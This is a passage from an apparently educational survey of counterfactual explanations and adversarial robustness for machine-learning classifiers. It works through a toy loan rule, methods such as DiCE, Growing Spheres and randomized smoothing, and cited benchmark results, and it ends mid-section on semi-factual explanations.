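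In the final explanations, person 1 would have an average predicted score with an LSAT of 34.0, person 2 with 32.4 and person 5 with 34.9. Persons 1 and 2 started above average, so their predicted scores had to fall. Persons 3 and 4 would need to be white and have LSATs of 33.5 and 35.8, respectively.

The explanations for persons 3 and 4 are evidence that the network's predictions for them depend on race, because an unnecessary change of race would only have added distance. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. All five explanations are for the same network, and three of them do not mention race. Similarly, in the toy case, "you would have got the loan with an income of 50" does not mention debt, although debt counts double. Dependence on race does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, since the law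 may allow a justification.

The method treats every feature as independent of the others, although a higher income may come with a new job or address. Wachter and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that it does little harm when an applicant is checking her data for errors. If the lender has recorded her income wrongly, a counterfactual about income alone may help her find the mistake. The defence is weaker when she wants advice on what to do next.

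### Searching without gradients

An outsider usually has no gradients for the optimiser to follow. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, introduced Growing Spheres, which needs only the classifier's labels and no data apart from the input itself. With all features scaled to the same range, it works as follows:

1. Draw random points within a small radius of the input and get their labels.
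2. If any point has a different label, halve the radius and draw again, until none does.
3. Draw points from the next thin shell outwards, then the next, until one gets a different label.
4. Take the nearest such point and restore its features to their original values, smallest change first, for as long as the label stays different.

Suppose the nearest approved point for the toy applicant has an income of 42.1, a debt of 10.8 and 2.3 years at her address, where she has actually lived for 2 years. The last step restores the 2 years, and the model still approves. Restoring her income of 40 would lower the score to 18.4, a refusal, so the method stops and returns a change to both income and debt. It misses the simpler option of cutting debt by 5. Laugel and colleagues measure the size of a change as the L2 distance plus a penalty for each changed feature. With a penalty of 1, the method's answer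 has a size of 6.7 and the simpler one has a size of 6. They present the two-stage procedure as an approximation, so it can miss the smallest change, as it does here.

One of their examples is a model that used 58 features to predict whether a news article would get more than 1,400 shares. For one unpopular article, the prediction flipped with changes to only two features: the shares of the least-shared article it referenced and a measure of its keywords' popularity. The search used 10,000 points per shell, far more queries than a lender would let an applicant make. It also does nothing to keep the points realistic. Laugel and colleagues accept this because they want to explain the classifier rather than the world, and they note the resemblance to adversarial examples, small alterations designed to fool a model.

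Genetic algorithms also need only the model's outputs. They rank candidate inputs by whether they flip the output and how close they are to the original, then mix and randomly alter the best ones. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reports that evolutionary methods like these are common for models without gradients, such as decision trees, and are the most popular choice for categorical features. A genetic algorithm can swap "renting" for "owning" at random, whereas a gradient step would land somewhere in between. Like Growing Spheres, these methods usually cannot guarantee that they find the closest counterfactual.

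### Several answers, and feasible ones

The closest counterfactual is of little use to an applicant who cannot act on it. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, propose giving her several different ones. Their method, DiCE, searches for k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ together by minimising:

average yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + λ₁ × average dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × det(K)

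The first two terms are similar to Wachter's. The third rewards variety through det(K), the determinant of a table K in which the entry for two counterfactuals is 1 / (1 + the distance between them). For two counterfactuals with an entry of s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 if they are identical, because s is then 1. "Raise income by 10" and "raise income by 11" are 0.05 apart when the MAD-weighted differences are averaged over income and debt, which gives a determinant of 0.09. "Raise income by 10" and "cut debt by 5" are 1.5 apart, which gives 0.84, so DiCE favours this pair.

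For the first term, yloss, DiCE uses a hinge loss instead of Wachter's squared penalty. A squared penalty with a target of 1 keeps pushing the probability towards 1 after the label has flipped, which makes the changes larger than they need to be. The hinge loss falls to zero once the wanted class has a probability of about 73%, safely past the boundary at 50%.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets about income, loans, credit risk and bail. For neural networks, nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when they asked for ten at once. Restarting a search from random points gave more duplicates and failures as they asked for more counterfactuals. The variety put DiCE's counterfactuals farther from the original input on average. The published method follows gradients, but Artelt and colleagues list DiCE among the evolutionary methods, and others have run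 it on tree models.

Variety alone does not make advice feasible. One of the people in the income data was a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education who worked in a service job. DiCE listed four ways for the model to predict that she earned over $50,000:

- be a married man of 65 with a master's degree
- be 34 and self-employed, with a doctorate
- be 47 and married, with a white-collar job and a 33-hour week
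- be married, with a professional degree and a 57-hour week

All four tell a developer something about the model, including that marriage and sex may affect its predictions. As advice, the first is useless.

DiCE therefore lets the user say which features may change and within what range. Suppose the toy applicant cannot earn more than 45. The nearest counterfactual now raises her income by 5 and cuts her debt by 2.5, at a MAD-weighted distance of 1.5 instead of 1. If she cannot reduce her debt either, no counterfactual exists. Ranges for single features cannot rule out impossible combinations, such as gaining a degree while getting younger, so Mothilal and colleagues filter these out afterwards with rules about cause and effect.

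*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) distinguishes between two requirements for counterfactuals, actionability and plausibility. An actionable counterfactual leaves fixed features unchanged and respects rules such as age only going up. In this literature, a counterfactual is plausible if the changed input resembles the real data, whether or not people find the explanation convincing. An income of 50 with a debt of 15 may be plausible but still out of this applicant's reach.

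### How hard is it to find the closest one?

The difficulty of finding the closest counterfactual depends on the model. Artelt and colleagues collected the known results and found fast exact algorithms for single linear classifiers, like the toy rule, and for single decision trees. For neural networks with the common ReLU units, the problem is NP-complete. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem is also NP-complete for an ensemble of linear classifiers, although it is easy for each classifier alone. Even for a single linear classifier, it becomes NP-complete if the counterfactual must be plausible and a neural network judges which inputs are realistic.

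Artelt and colleagues proved that finding an approximate answer can be just as hard as finding an exact one. They studied Wachter's objective, which adds a penalty for missing the target to a penalty for changing the input, in models with yes-or-no inputs. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within any fixed multiple of the best possible value, or even within a multiple that grows exponentially with the size of the model. This holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, ensembles of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models. The proofs use 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. A model can encode such a list, so finding a good counterfactual would amount to solving the 3-SAT problem.

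These results concern the worst case. The problem may be much easier for a particular lender's network, and the theorems do not cover continuous features such as income, for which the general question remains open. Artelt and colleagues suggest that researchers should often settle for a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of the best one. For an applicant, this means it is easy to verify that a change would have been enough, but often hard to verify that no smaller change would have been.

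### What a counterfactual guarantees

A valid counterfactual shows that one changed input gets a different output, and people can easily read more into it. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, set out nine properties that one might want from a method and worked out which can hold together. Their example is a classifier that plans an outing with a friend. It picks the beach on hot days. It picks the mountain if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and she likes skiing. Otherwise it picks the cinema. They find five types of counterfactual:

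| Type | What it identifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Values that every input in the class has | A beach trip always needs a hot day |
| Local necessary | Values in this input that change the output whatever replaces them | A climber goes to the mountain on a mild day; any other temperature changes the plan |
| Global sufficient | Values that rule out the class for everyone | A skier on a freezing day never goes to the cinema |
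| Sceptical sufficient | Values that rule out the class for everyone, all of them new to this input | A reader goes to the cinema on a freezing day; nobody goes there on a hot one |
| Credulous sufficient | New values that change the output if the rest of this input stays the same | The reader would go to the mountain if she liked skiing |

The last type is the weakest. For example, a friend who likes skiing goes to the mountain on a freezing day but to the cinema on a mild one. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods, including those that minimise a distance, produce this type. "You would have got the loan with an income of 50" is also of this type, because it no longer holds if her debt has risen to 25 by the time she reapplies.

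Stronger types are not always available. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can, for every classifier, always name something in the applicant's own data that would change the decision whatever replaced it. The reader on a freezing day is a case where this is impossible. She would still go to the cinema if she liked climbing, or if the day were mild, and some ways of changing both also leave her there.

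Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, offer a compromise, which is to state what has to stay the same. Their explanations divide the features into three groups: those to change, with their new values, those to keep fixed, and those that may take any value. For the toy applicant, one such explanation is "raise your income to 50 and keep your debt at 15, and the model will approve you however long you have lived at your address." The calculation has two stages:

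1. Start with permission to change every feature. Withdraw the permission for one feature at a time, as long as some change to the remaining ones can still flip the output.
2. Start from the flipped input with every feature fixed. Release the unchanged features one at a time, as long as the new output holds for every value they could take.

Each step must determine whether any input at all meets a condition. Sampling is not enough for this, so a solver has to analyse the model's full internals. The method also minimises the set of features that change but not the size of the changes, so it might produce a counterfactual that triples an income when small changes to two features would be enough.

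Ignatiev and colleagues compared it with three earlier methods on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, which had 27 features on average. They checked every proposed counterfactual against the model:

| Model | Method | Valid counterfactuals | Average features changed | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ensembles | DiCE | 3,754 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Tree ensembles | Growing Spheres | 3,755 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
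| Tree ensembles | Wachter | 3,461 | 20.6 | 41.1 |
| Neural networks | DiCE | 3,755 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Neural networks | Growing Spheres | 3,692 | 9.8 | 27.6 |
| Neural networks | Wachter | 3,357 | 20.1 | 4.2 |

The formal method succeeded every time and changed about 2 features on average. It took 2.1 seconds per prediction for the tree ensembles and 0.3 seconds for the networks. Wachter's method changed about 20 features, so its answers were not sparse like those in the law-school experiment. A likely reason is that an optimiser slightly changes every feature and rarely returns one to exactly its original value.

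The guarantee for neural networks is narrow. On average, about 21 features had to stay fixed, compared with 8 for the tree ensembles, so little else about the applicant could change. The networks were also tiny, with at most 1,121 trainable parameters, and the experiments do not show whether the solvers could handle much larger ones.

The same experiments showed that there is rarely a single closest counterfactual. For the tree ensembles, the researchers tried to list every counterfactual that changed the fewest possible features, treating values between the same two thresholds as one. The search ran past its five-minute limit for 428 predictions. For the rest, the median number of equally close counterfactuals was 19, and the highest was 17,697. An applicant who is shown only one of them can't tell that it was chosen over others that were just as close.

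### Comparing the methods

Papers that introduce a new method usually test it on their own choice of data, models and measures, so their results are hard to compare. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets under the same conditions. It measured validity, distance from the original input, the share of features changed, plausibility and running time, and found that no method was best at everything.

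Among the methods that explain one prediction at a time, CCHVAE and PPCEF almost always produced valid counterfactuals and scored well on plausibility. Both use generative models trained on the data to keep their counterfactuals realistic. SACE's counterfactuals stayed closest to the real data but were much further from the original inputs. Wachter's method and CADEX found counterfactuals closer to the inputs, but these were often unlike the real data. DiCE and CEGP changed the fewest features. Average running times ranged from under a second for Wachter's method to over 470 seconds for CEGP.

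PPCEF's plausibility result calls for some caution. The benchmark measured plausibility with a normalising flow, a type of model that estimates how probable an input is, and PPCEF uses one to construct its counterfactuals. Furman and another of the benchmark's authors also helped develop PPCEF. Neither fact makes the result wrong, but a method is likely to do well on a measure so close to its own objective.

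CEL also covers global methods, which look for one change that works for many people. AReS, which applies the same fixed change to everyone, had a validity of only 0.17 on a census dataset. Even under the toy rule, the income an applicant needs depends on her debt, so no single raise works for everyone. GLOBE-CE fixes the direction of the change but lets the amount vary, and its changes were almost always valid.

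Stefanowski notes that very similar methods can recommend quite different changes, and that measures of quality often conflict. He and his colleagues suggest running several methods and discarding any counterfactual if another is better on at least one measure and no worse on the rest. If too many remain, they suggest choosing the one closest to a hypothetical counterfactual with the best value on every measure. This makes the trade-off explicit, but the recommended change still depends on which measures are chosen.

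### Counterfactuals as legal explanations

The Austrian phone customer was refused a contract that would have cost €10 a month, and the credit assessor, Dun & Bradstreet, had told her only that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be an adequate explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It added that the Austrian court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, one telling her how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, but the judgment leaves the decision to the national court and does not specify which variations a company must report or how to choose them. It also requires that people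 can understand which of their data the decision used. One counterfactual about income would not meet that requirement, since it would not tell the applicant that the lender had also used her debt.

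## How small a change flips the output?

Sometimes the size of a change matters more than its content. An auditor will want to know if a lender's decision flips when an applicant's income rises by a trivial amount. With images, a change too small for anyone to see can make a classifier mistake one object for another. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

### The robustness radius

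The robustness radius of an input is the distance to the nearest input with a different output, under a stated distance measure. For a linear rule there is an exact formula, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give for L2 distance:

radius = |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖₂

The top of the fraction is the gap between the score and the threshold. The bottom is the L2 length of the list of weights. The refused applicant's score is 10 short of the threshold, and the weights are 1 for income and −2 for debt:

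| Distance measure | Calculation | Radius | Nearest approved application |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 10 / √(1² + 2²) | 4.47 | Income 42, debt 11 |
| L-infinity | 10 / (1 + 2) | 3.33 | Income 43.33, debt 11.67 |

The L-infinity radius is smaller because income and debt can both move by 3.33 and the distance is still 3.33.

A small radius is sometimes correct. Every lending rule has to switch from refusal to approval somewhere, and applicants close to that point have small radii. For a clear photograph of a dog, a small radius is a fault, because no invisible change should alter the label. A large radius can also be a fault, if the output stays the same when it should change.

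### Upper and lower bounds

The radius is the distance to the closest counterfactual, so computing it for a neural network is as hard as finding that counterfactual. Researchers usually give a range instead of an exact value.

Any input with a different output gives an upper bound on the radius. Applicant A, with an income of 40 and a debt of 10, got the loan and is 5 away from the refused applicant, so the radius is at most 5. But a search that finds no flip doesn't prove that none exists, because a better search might find one. Cohen and colleagues note that many classifiers seemed robust until someone attacked them with a stronger method.

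A lower bound requires a certificate, a proof that no input within a certain distance gets a different output. Exact methods determine whether a flip exists within that distance, but as of 2019 they had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods handle larger networks but sometimes fail to certify an input even though no flip exists.

One conservative method finds a lower bound on the radius from the Lipschitz constant K, the most the score can change per unit of distance. If the score is 10 short of the threshold, the radius is at least 10/K. For the toy rule, K is √5, or about 2.24, so this lower bound equals the exact radius of 4.47. An auditor who knew only that K is at most 4 could certify a radius of no more than 2.5.

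Multiplying the constants of a neural network's layers gives an upper limit on K, but this limit can be far too high. Suppose the first layer doubles one feature and halves another, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. Together the layers leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Using 4 instead makes the certified radius a quarter of what it could be.

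In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid most of this loss by building the network from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them. Earlier networks of this kind mostly had 32 million parameters or fewer, and making them larger soon stopped helping. Hu and colleagues trained networks with one to two billion parameters, and the results kept improving with size.

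### Measuring the radius with labels alone

An auditor who sees only labels can still measure an upper bound. She starts from the refused application and any approved one, tests the point halfway between them, and keeps halving the stretch in which the label switches. This locates the boundary along one line. Then she tries other lines and keeps the shortest distance:

| Direction from the refused applicant | Distance to the boundary (L2) |
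|---|---|
| Raise income only | 10 |
| Cut debt only | 5 |
| Towards an approved applicant with an income of 44 and a debt of 9 | 4.51 |

The third line comes within 1% of the true radius. A few lines are enough with two features, but random lines hardly help with a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which consists of about 150,000 numbers. If the boundary is flat and 1 unit away at its nearest point, a random direction typically reaches it only after several hundred units, or leads away from it. This is why a lot of random noise can leave a photograph's label unchanged, while a tiny, well-chosen change flips it. Practical methods therefore use each boundary point they find to choose a better direction for the next attempt.

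Another option is to train a substitute model on the classifier's outputs and search that instead, since a change that flips one model's output often flips another's. Timo Freiesleben, in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, considers this more questionable for explanations than for attacks, because an explanation has to be faithful to the original model. An auditor who only wants to measure the smallest change that flips the output can check each flip on the real classifier. The size of any confirmed flip is an upper bound on that smallest change, however she found it.

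### Randomized smoothing

Labels alone can also provide a lower bound, but for a slightly different classifier. Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a smoothed one whose robustness is easier to certify. In the version that Cohen and colleagues analysed, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random Gaussian noise to each. The standard deviation σ sets the strength of the noise.
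2. Submit the copies to the original classifier and count the labels. The most common label is the smoothed classifier's output.
3. Use the counts to estimate p_A, the probability of the most common label, and p_B, the probability of the runner-up. To be safe, take a low estimate of p_A and a high estimate of p_B.
4. Compute the certified L2 radius:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

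In the proof, the worst arrangement of classes for the smoothed classifier, given these probabilities, is a flat boundary at right angles to the change. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the near side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations away, a distance of 0.64. Moving the input by less than this leaves more than half of the copies on the near side, so the most common label stays the same. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the probabilities alone.

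The toy rule has a flat boundary, so smoothing recovers its exact radius. With noise of standard deviation 5 on each feature, the lender would refuse about 81.4% of the copies. This corresponds to 0.894 standard deviations, so the radius is 5 × 0.894 = 4.47.

However, the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original. Suppose a fault in the lender's program makes it approve anyone with an income of exactly 40.01. The applicant's income is 40, so the true radius is now 0.01. Noisy copies almost never land on exactly 40.01, so the counts and the certificate stay the same. The certificate would be correct for a lender that decided by majority vote over noisy copies of each application. An auditor who applied it to the actual program would miss the fault.

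Smoothing also needs many queries. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, this procedure cannot certify a radius above about 1.9 when σ is 0.5. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. The researchers trained their classifiers on noisy images to offset this, but accuracy still fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

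### How robust are image classifiers?

Early measurements found very small radii. *DeepFool* (2015) introduced a search that treats the boundary near the input as flat, uses the linear formula to step to it, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. The search fooled the best classifiers of the time with changes about a thousand times smaller than the image itself. These changes were on average five times smaller than those from one earlier method, so the earlier figures had made classifiers look more robust than they were. DeepFool's figures are also upper bounds on the smallest change that flips the label.

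DeepFool flipped the output of LeNet, a well-trained network, on over 90% of test images from the MNIST set of handwritten digits without changing any pixel by more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this result as typical of common image classifiers, for which almost every test image lies very close to a decision boundary.

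Researchers have since trained classifiers specifically for robustness. They report certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and with a certified radius of at least a given size. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives these results for its own method on MNIST and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10:

| Dataset | Largest change to any pixel (L-infinity) | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
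|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 94.0% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 (about 0.008) | 65.1% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (about 0.031) | 35.8% | 53.7% |

Changes of 0.1 flipped nearly every image of a handwritten digit for LeNet, but there is now a proof for nearly every image that no change of that size can flip it. Photographs are much harder. Only about a third have a certificate at a limit of 8/255, which is about 3% of the brightness range. An older method, SORTNET, does slightly better at that limit, at 40.4%. Achieving these results also lowers the classifier's ordinary accuracy considerably.

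Progress on ImageNet has been slower. Certified accuracy in 2019 was 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 19% at 2. A radius of 1 is enough to turn one black pixel white, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reached 32.7% at a radius of 1.5 and 24.8% at 2. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt improved on earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8%, and its certificates have no probability of error.

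Certification has also become faster. The method in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) beat every earlier ImageNet method in the paper's comparison except those that use diffusion models, a type of image generator. It ran 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion methods.

### Does the smallest flipping change explain anything?

Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples can both be found by searching for the closest input with a different output. Yet the results seem very different, because a loan applicant can understand "You would have got the loan with an income of 50", but nobody can make sense of a faint pattern of altered pixels that changes a classifier's output from "building" to "car". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call this difference the explanatory divide.

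Wachter and colleagues had already called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". They argued that it explains less because adversarial searches use unsuitable distance measures that spread tiny changes over many pixels, and because the resulting images fall outside the space of real images and so do not describe a possible world.

Browne and Swift reject both reasons. They argue that the distance measure isn't the problem, because changing fewer pixels doesn't help. Su and co-workers had shown that changing a single pixel is often enough to flip an image's label, and knowing which pixel it was explains nothing. Browne and Swift also reject the argument about possible worlds, because adversarial images can occur in the real world. The images can still fool a classifier after someone prints them and photographs the printout.

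Browne and Swift argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally the same but differ in what their features mean. People understand income and debt, and they can object if a lender uses age or race. The redness of one pixel means nothing by itself, so a counterfactual for an image would need features that people can name. Browne and Swift imagine an explanation that an image was labelled "building" because a hidden unit that responds to hubcaps had an activation of 0.32, and that it would have been labelled "car" at 0.87. In 2020 they doubted that this would work in general, because although researchers had found a unit that responded to many kinds of sports ball, they had also found one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

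Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are themselves different, because some counterfactuals are not adversarial examples. In Freiesleben's thought experiment, a classifier of handwritten digits never makes a mistake. A search could still find a counterfactual for a 3, such as a similar-looking 9 that the classifier correctly calls a 9. It could never find an adversarial example, because those must be misclassified.

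He adds a less important difference, which is that closeness matters more for counterfactuals than for attacks. An attacker can use any misclassified input that is close enough, and may prefer one further past the boundary because it is more likely to fool other models too. A counterfactual should be as close as possible, since otherwise it may include changes that had no effect on the output. For example, an approved application with an income of 50 and 12 years at the same address would wrongly suggest that the time at the address mattered.

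His loan example is also a problem for the view that the difference lies in whether the features are meaningful. An applicant gets a loan by reporting two more pets than she has. Everyone understands what a pet is, but this is still a trick, because she is no more likely to repay.

The misclassification requirement has its own difficulty because it needs a correct answer to compare the output with. A picture of a 3 has one, but an application that nobody has approved yet may not. Browne and Swift point out that when an institution uses a prediction to make a decision, there may be no truth independent of that decision. Freiesleben accepts that his definition covers only inputs with a true label.

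He also explains why the same search tends to produce explanations for loans and adversarial examples for images. The training images are a tiny part of all possible images, and images from different classes are usually far apart. The nearest input with a different label is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier's labels are unreliable for such inputs. A loan model has fewer features and simpler relationships between them, so a small change is more likely to produce a realistic application that the model classifies sensibly.

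A competing account would make adversarial examples more informative. Freiesleben reports that Ilyas and co-workers traced them to patterns in the training data that predict the class but that people do not use. On this account, the faint pixel pattern accurately shows what the classifier relies on and fails as an explanation only because people cannot read it.

### How similar are the algorithms?

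Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the algorithms instead of the definitions. They proved that, for a model that is linear near the input, the distance between the results of Wachter's method and those of two well-known attacks has an upper limit. The attacks are DeepFool and a method by Carlini and Wagner. With suitable settings, all three make the same change:

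change = (gap / ‖w‖₂²) × w

For the refused applicant, this change is 10/5 × (1, −2), and it gives the nearest approved application by L2 distance, with an income of 42 and a debt of 11. The same calculation can be used to advise an applicant or to attack the classifier.

The researchers found a similar match between C-CHVAE, which searches for counterfactuals, and NAE, which searches for "natural" adversarial examples. Both methods search with a generative model, and their objectives are identical if they use the same generator and are allowed to change every feature.

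Pawelczyk and colleagues then ran the methods on data about income, bail and credit. For each person, they ranked the features by how each method changed them. On the income and bail data, the average correlation between two methods' rankings was between 0.90 and 1.00 when both followed gradients or both used generative models. It was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 when one followed gradients and the other used a generative model. So the rankings depended more on the type of search than on whether the method was designed to explain a classifier or to attack it.

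The experiment made the methods more alike than they usually are, because all of them used L2 distance and could change every feature, including those that no applicant can change. With MAD-weighted L1 distance, the counterfactual for the toy applicant would be an income of 50 with no change in debt, which DeepFool would not find. The study also did not test whether the changed inputs were misclassified, so it does not refute Freiesleben's distinction. It does show that running a counterfactual algorithm does not guarantee an explanation. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask how a decision-maker could tell an attack from someone following a counterfactual explanation. The algorithm's output alone is not enough to tell them apart, because the difference depends on whether the applicant has really changed her circumstances.

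### What people change and what algorithms change

Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, asked people to make counterfactuals by hand. They trained one network on MNIST digits and another on QuickDraw, a collection of 20-second doodles, then selected images that the networks had got wrong. Forty-two computer science students each edited 50 digits, and five people each edited 30 doodles. For each image, participants saw the network's label and the correct one, then drew or erased pixels to help the network get it right. The researchers told half of the students editing digits to make the smallest possible changes.

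The researchers gave the same images to four algorithms. Min-Edit is Wachter's method. CEM-PN and VLK add terms that favour realistic images, and Revise searches with a generative model. The researchers averaged everyone's edits to get one human answer per image.

People made much larger changes than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK. Students told to change as little as possible made smaller edits than the others, but their edits were still larger than those of these algorithms. In one case, the network had labelled a doodle of a helicopter as a mushroom, and people added rotor blades. Three of the algorithms altered a few pixels so slightly that the picture looked the same, and Revise found no answer.

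The table gives two of the measures. The first is the network's confidence, averaged over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. The second is the performance of a simple nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the edited images and tested on ordinary ones. A score of 100 means that the edited images work as well as carefully chosen prototypes.

| Who made the change | Confidence: digits | Confidence: doodles | Value as training data: digits | Value as training data: doodles |
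|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 0.34 | 42.7 | 41.3 |
| CEM-PN | 0.59 | 0.19 | 43.2 | 41.5 |
| VLK | 0.66 | 0.31 | 49.3 | 45.9 |
| Revise | 0.33 | 0.16 | 45.8 | 49.4 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.71 | 50.1 | 56.0 |

The human edits were also closer to prototypes of the correct class, as measured inside the network. But Revise did far better than people on digits, scoring 0.32 against 0.06, on a measure of whether an image has close neighbours in the data. The doodle results come from only five participants.

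Delaney and colleagues conclude that people explain with meaningful features and do not minimise the change. This is good evidence of what people find natural but weaker evidence of what explains the network. The participants knew the correct answer and could not query the classifier, so they drew the features they expect a helicopter to have, such as rotor blades. When the near-invisible edits work, they show that this network's boundary was only a few pixels away. A developer would want to know this and could not learn it from the human drawing.

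The helicopter also shows the limits of defining adversarial examples by misclassification. If a slight change to the image makes the network label it "helicopter", that label is correct, so the altered image is not an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition. Yet a viewer still learns almost nothing from it about why the network first labelled the helicopter a mushroom. Freiesleben's definition separates adversarial examples from counterfactuals, but Browne and Swift better explain why some of them fail as explanations.

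### Keeping changed images realistic

An ordinary search can change each pixel independently, so most of the images it considers look like nothing in the real world. A generative model can restrict the search to realistic ones. Revise uses a variational autoencoder, which has two parts. An encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called its code, and a decoder turns a code back into an image. The search has four steps:

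1. Encode the original image.
2. Change the code slightly, in the direction that makes the classifier favour the wanted class, with a penalty for moving too far from the original image.
3. Decode the new code and submit the resulting image to the classifier.
4. Repeat until the label changes.

Every candidate is an image that the decoder can generate, so it should resemble the training data. But the decoder redraws the whole image, so parts unrelated to the label may change too. The search can also fail. Delaney and colleagues cite an earlier test in which Revise found no counterfactual for 22% of MNIST images, and it also failed on many of their doodles.

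VLK searches the pixels directly, using an autoencoder to guide the search. It penalises images that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, and it pulls the image towards a prototype of the target class, which is the average code of the five nearest examples. For photographs, researchers now use more powerful generators. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) describes ACE, which uses a diffusion model to turn adversarial noise into a visible, meaningful change, and StylEx, which trains a new image generator for each classifier it explains.

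Baia and Cavallaro object that these generators need a lot of computation, leave visual artefacts, sometimes omit objects and carry biases from their training data. The biases are the most serious problem for an explanation, because viewers may attribute them to the classifier. Suppose a generator was trained on photographs where helicopters nearly always appear against a clear sky. A search for the label "helicopter" might add rotor blades and also remove the clouds. A viewer could conclude that the classifier relies on clear skies when it ignores them. An investigator can test this by changing only the sky and querying the classifier again.

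Using a generator to make counterfactuals can also hide a weakness in the classifier. If the generator cannot produce the faint pixel patterns that flip a label, none of its counterfactuals will reveal them. The images look more sensible than adversarial examples partly because the search has excluded the inputs that the classifier handles worst.

Baia and Cavallaro propose DeX, a method that changes a photograph's embedding, the list of numbers that represents its content, without generating any images. They apply it to a classifier that uses the embedding to label a photograph private or public. One model describes the photograph in words, and another reduces the description to tags such as "woman" or "romantic moment". DeX then subtracts the direction for one, two or three tags from the embedding and checks whether the label flips. For a photograph of a driving licence, "license" is one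 of the tags it returns.

DeX gives an answer in words, but it must be able to edit the classifier's input embeddings, and it depends on how well subtraction removes a concept. Baia and Cavallaro tested addition, the reverse operation, by comparing the joint embedding of two concepts with the sum of their separate embeddings. The average cosine similarity was 0.61, where 1 means the same direction. They also found that removing "baby" from an image's embedding weakened "one year old", so a flip attributed to one tag may partly be due to related ones.

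## How much can change without flipping the output?

The refused applicant needs an income of 50 to get the loan. With an income of 49, her score would be 49 − 30 = 19, one short of the threshold, so the lender could tell her, "Even with an income of 49, we would have refused you." This is a semi-factual explanation, which changes the input in a way that looks important but leaves the output the same. An alterfactual explanation instead changes irrelevant features as much as possible, as in "We would have refused you however long you had lived at your address."

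### Even if

An income of 49 is 9 away from the applicant's actual income, about twice her robustness radius of 4.47. The radius is the distance to the nearest approval, and a semi-factual can move in a direction where approval is farther away.

Psychologists studied "even if" sentences before AI researchers did. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, describe experiments by McCloy and Byrne that used scenarios such as one in which Philip has an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. People saw his choice of dessert as less of a cause when told he would have reacted even to a banana split, and as more of a cause when told that another dessert would not have caused a reaction.

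This effect could mislead the applicant. After hearing about the income of 49, she may decide that income hardly matters, even though one more unit would have been enough. The lender would also have refused her with a debt of 11, since her score would have been 18. But with both that income and that debt, she would have scored 27 and got the loan.

Aryal and Keane set out six requirements for a good semi-factual:

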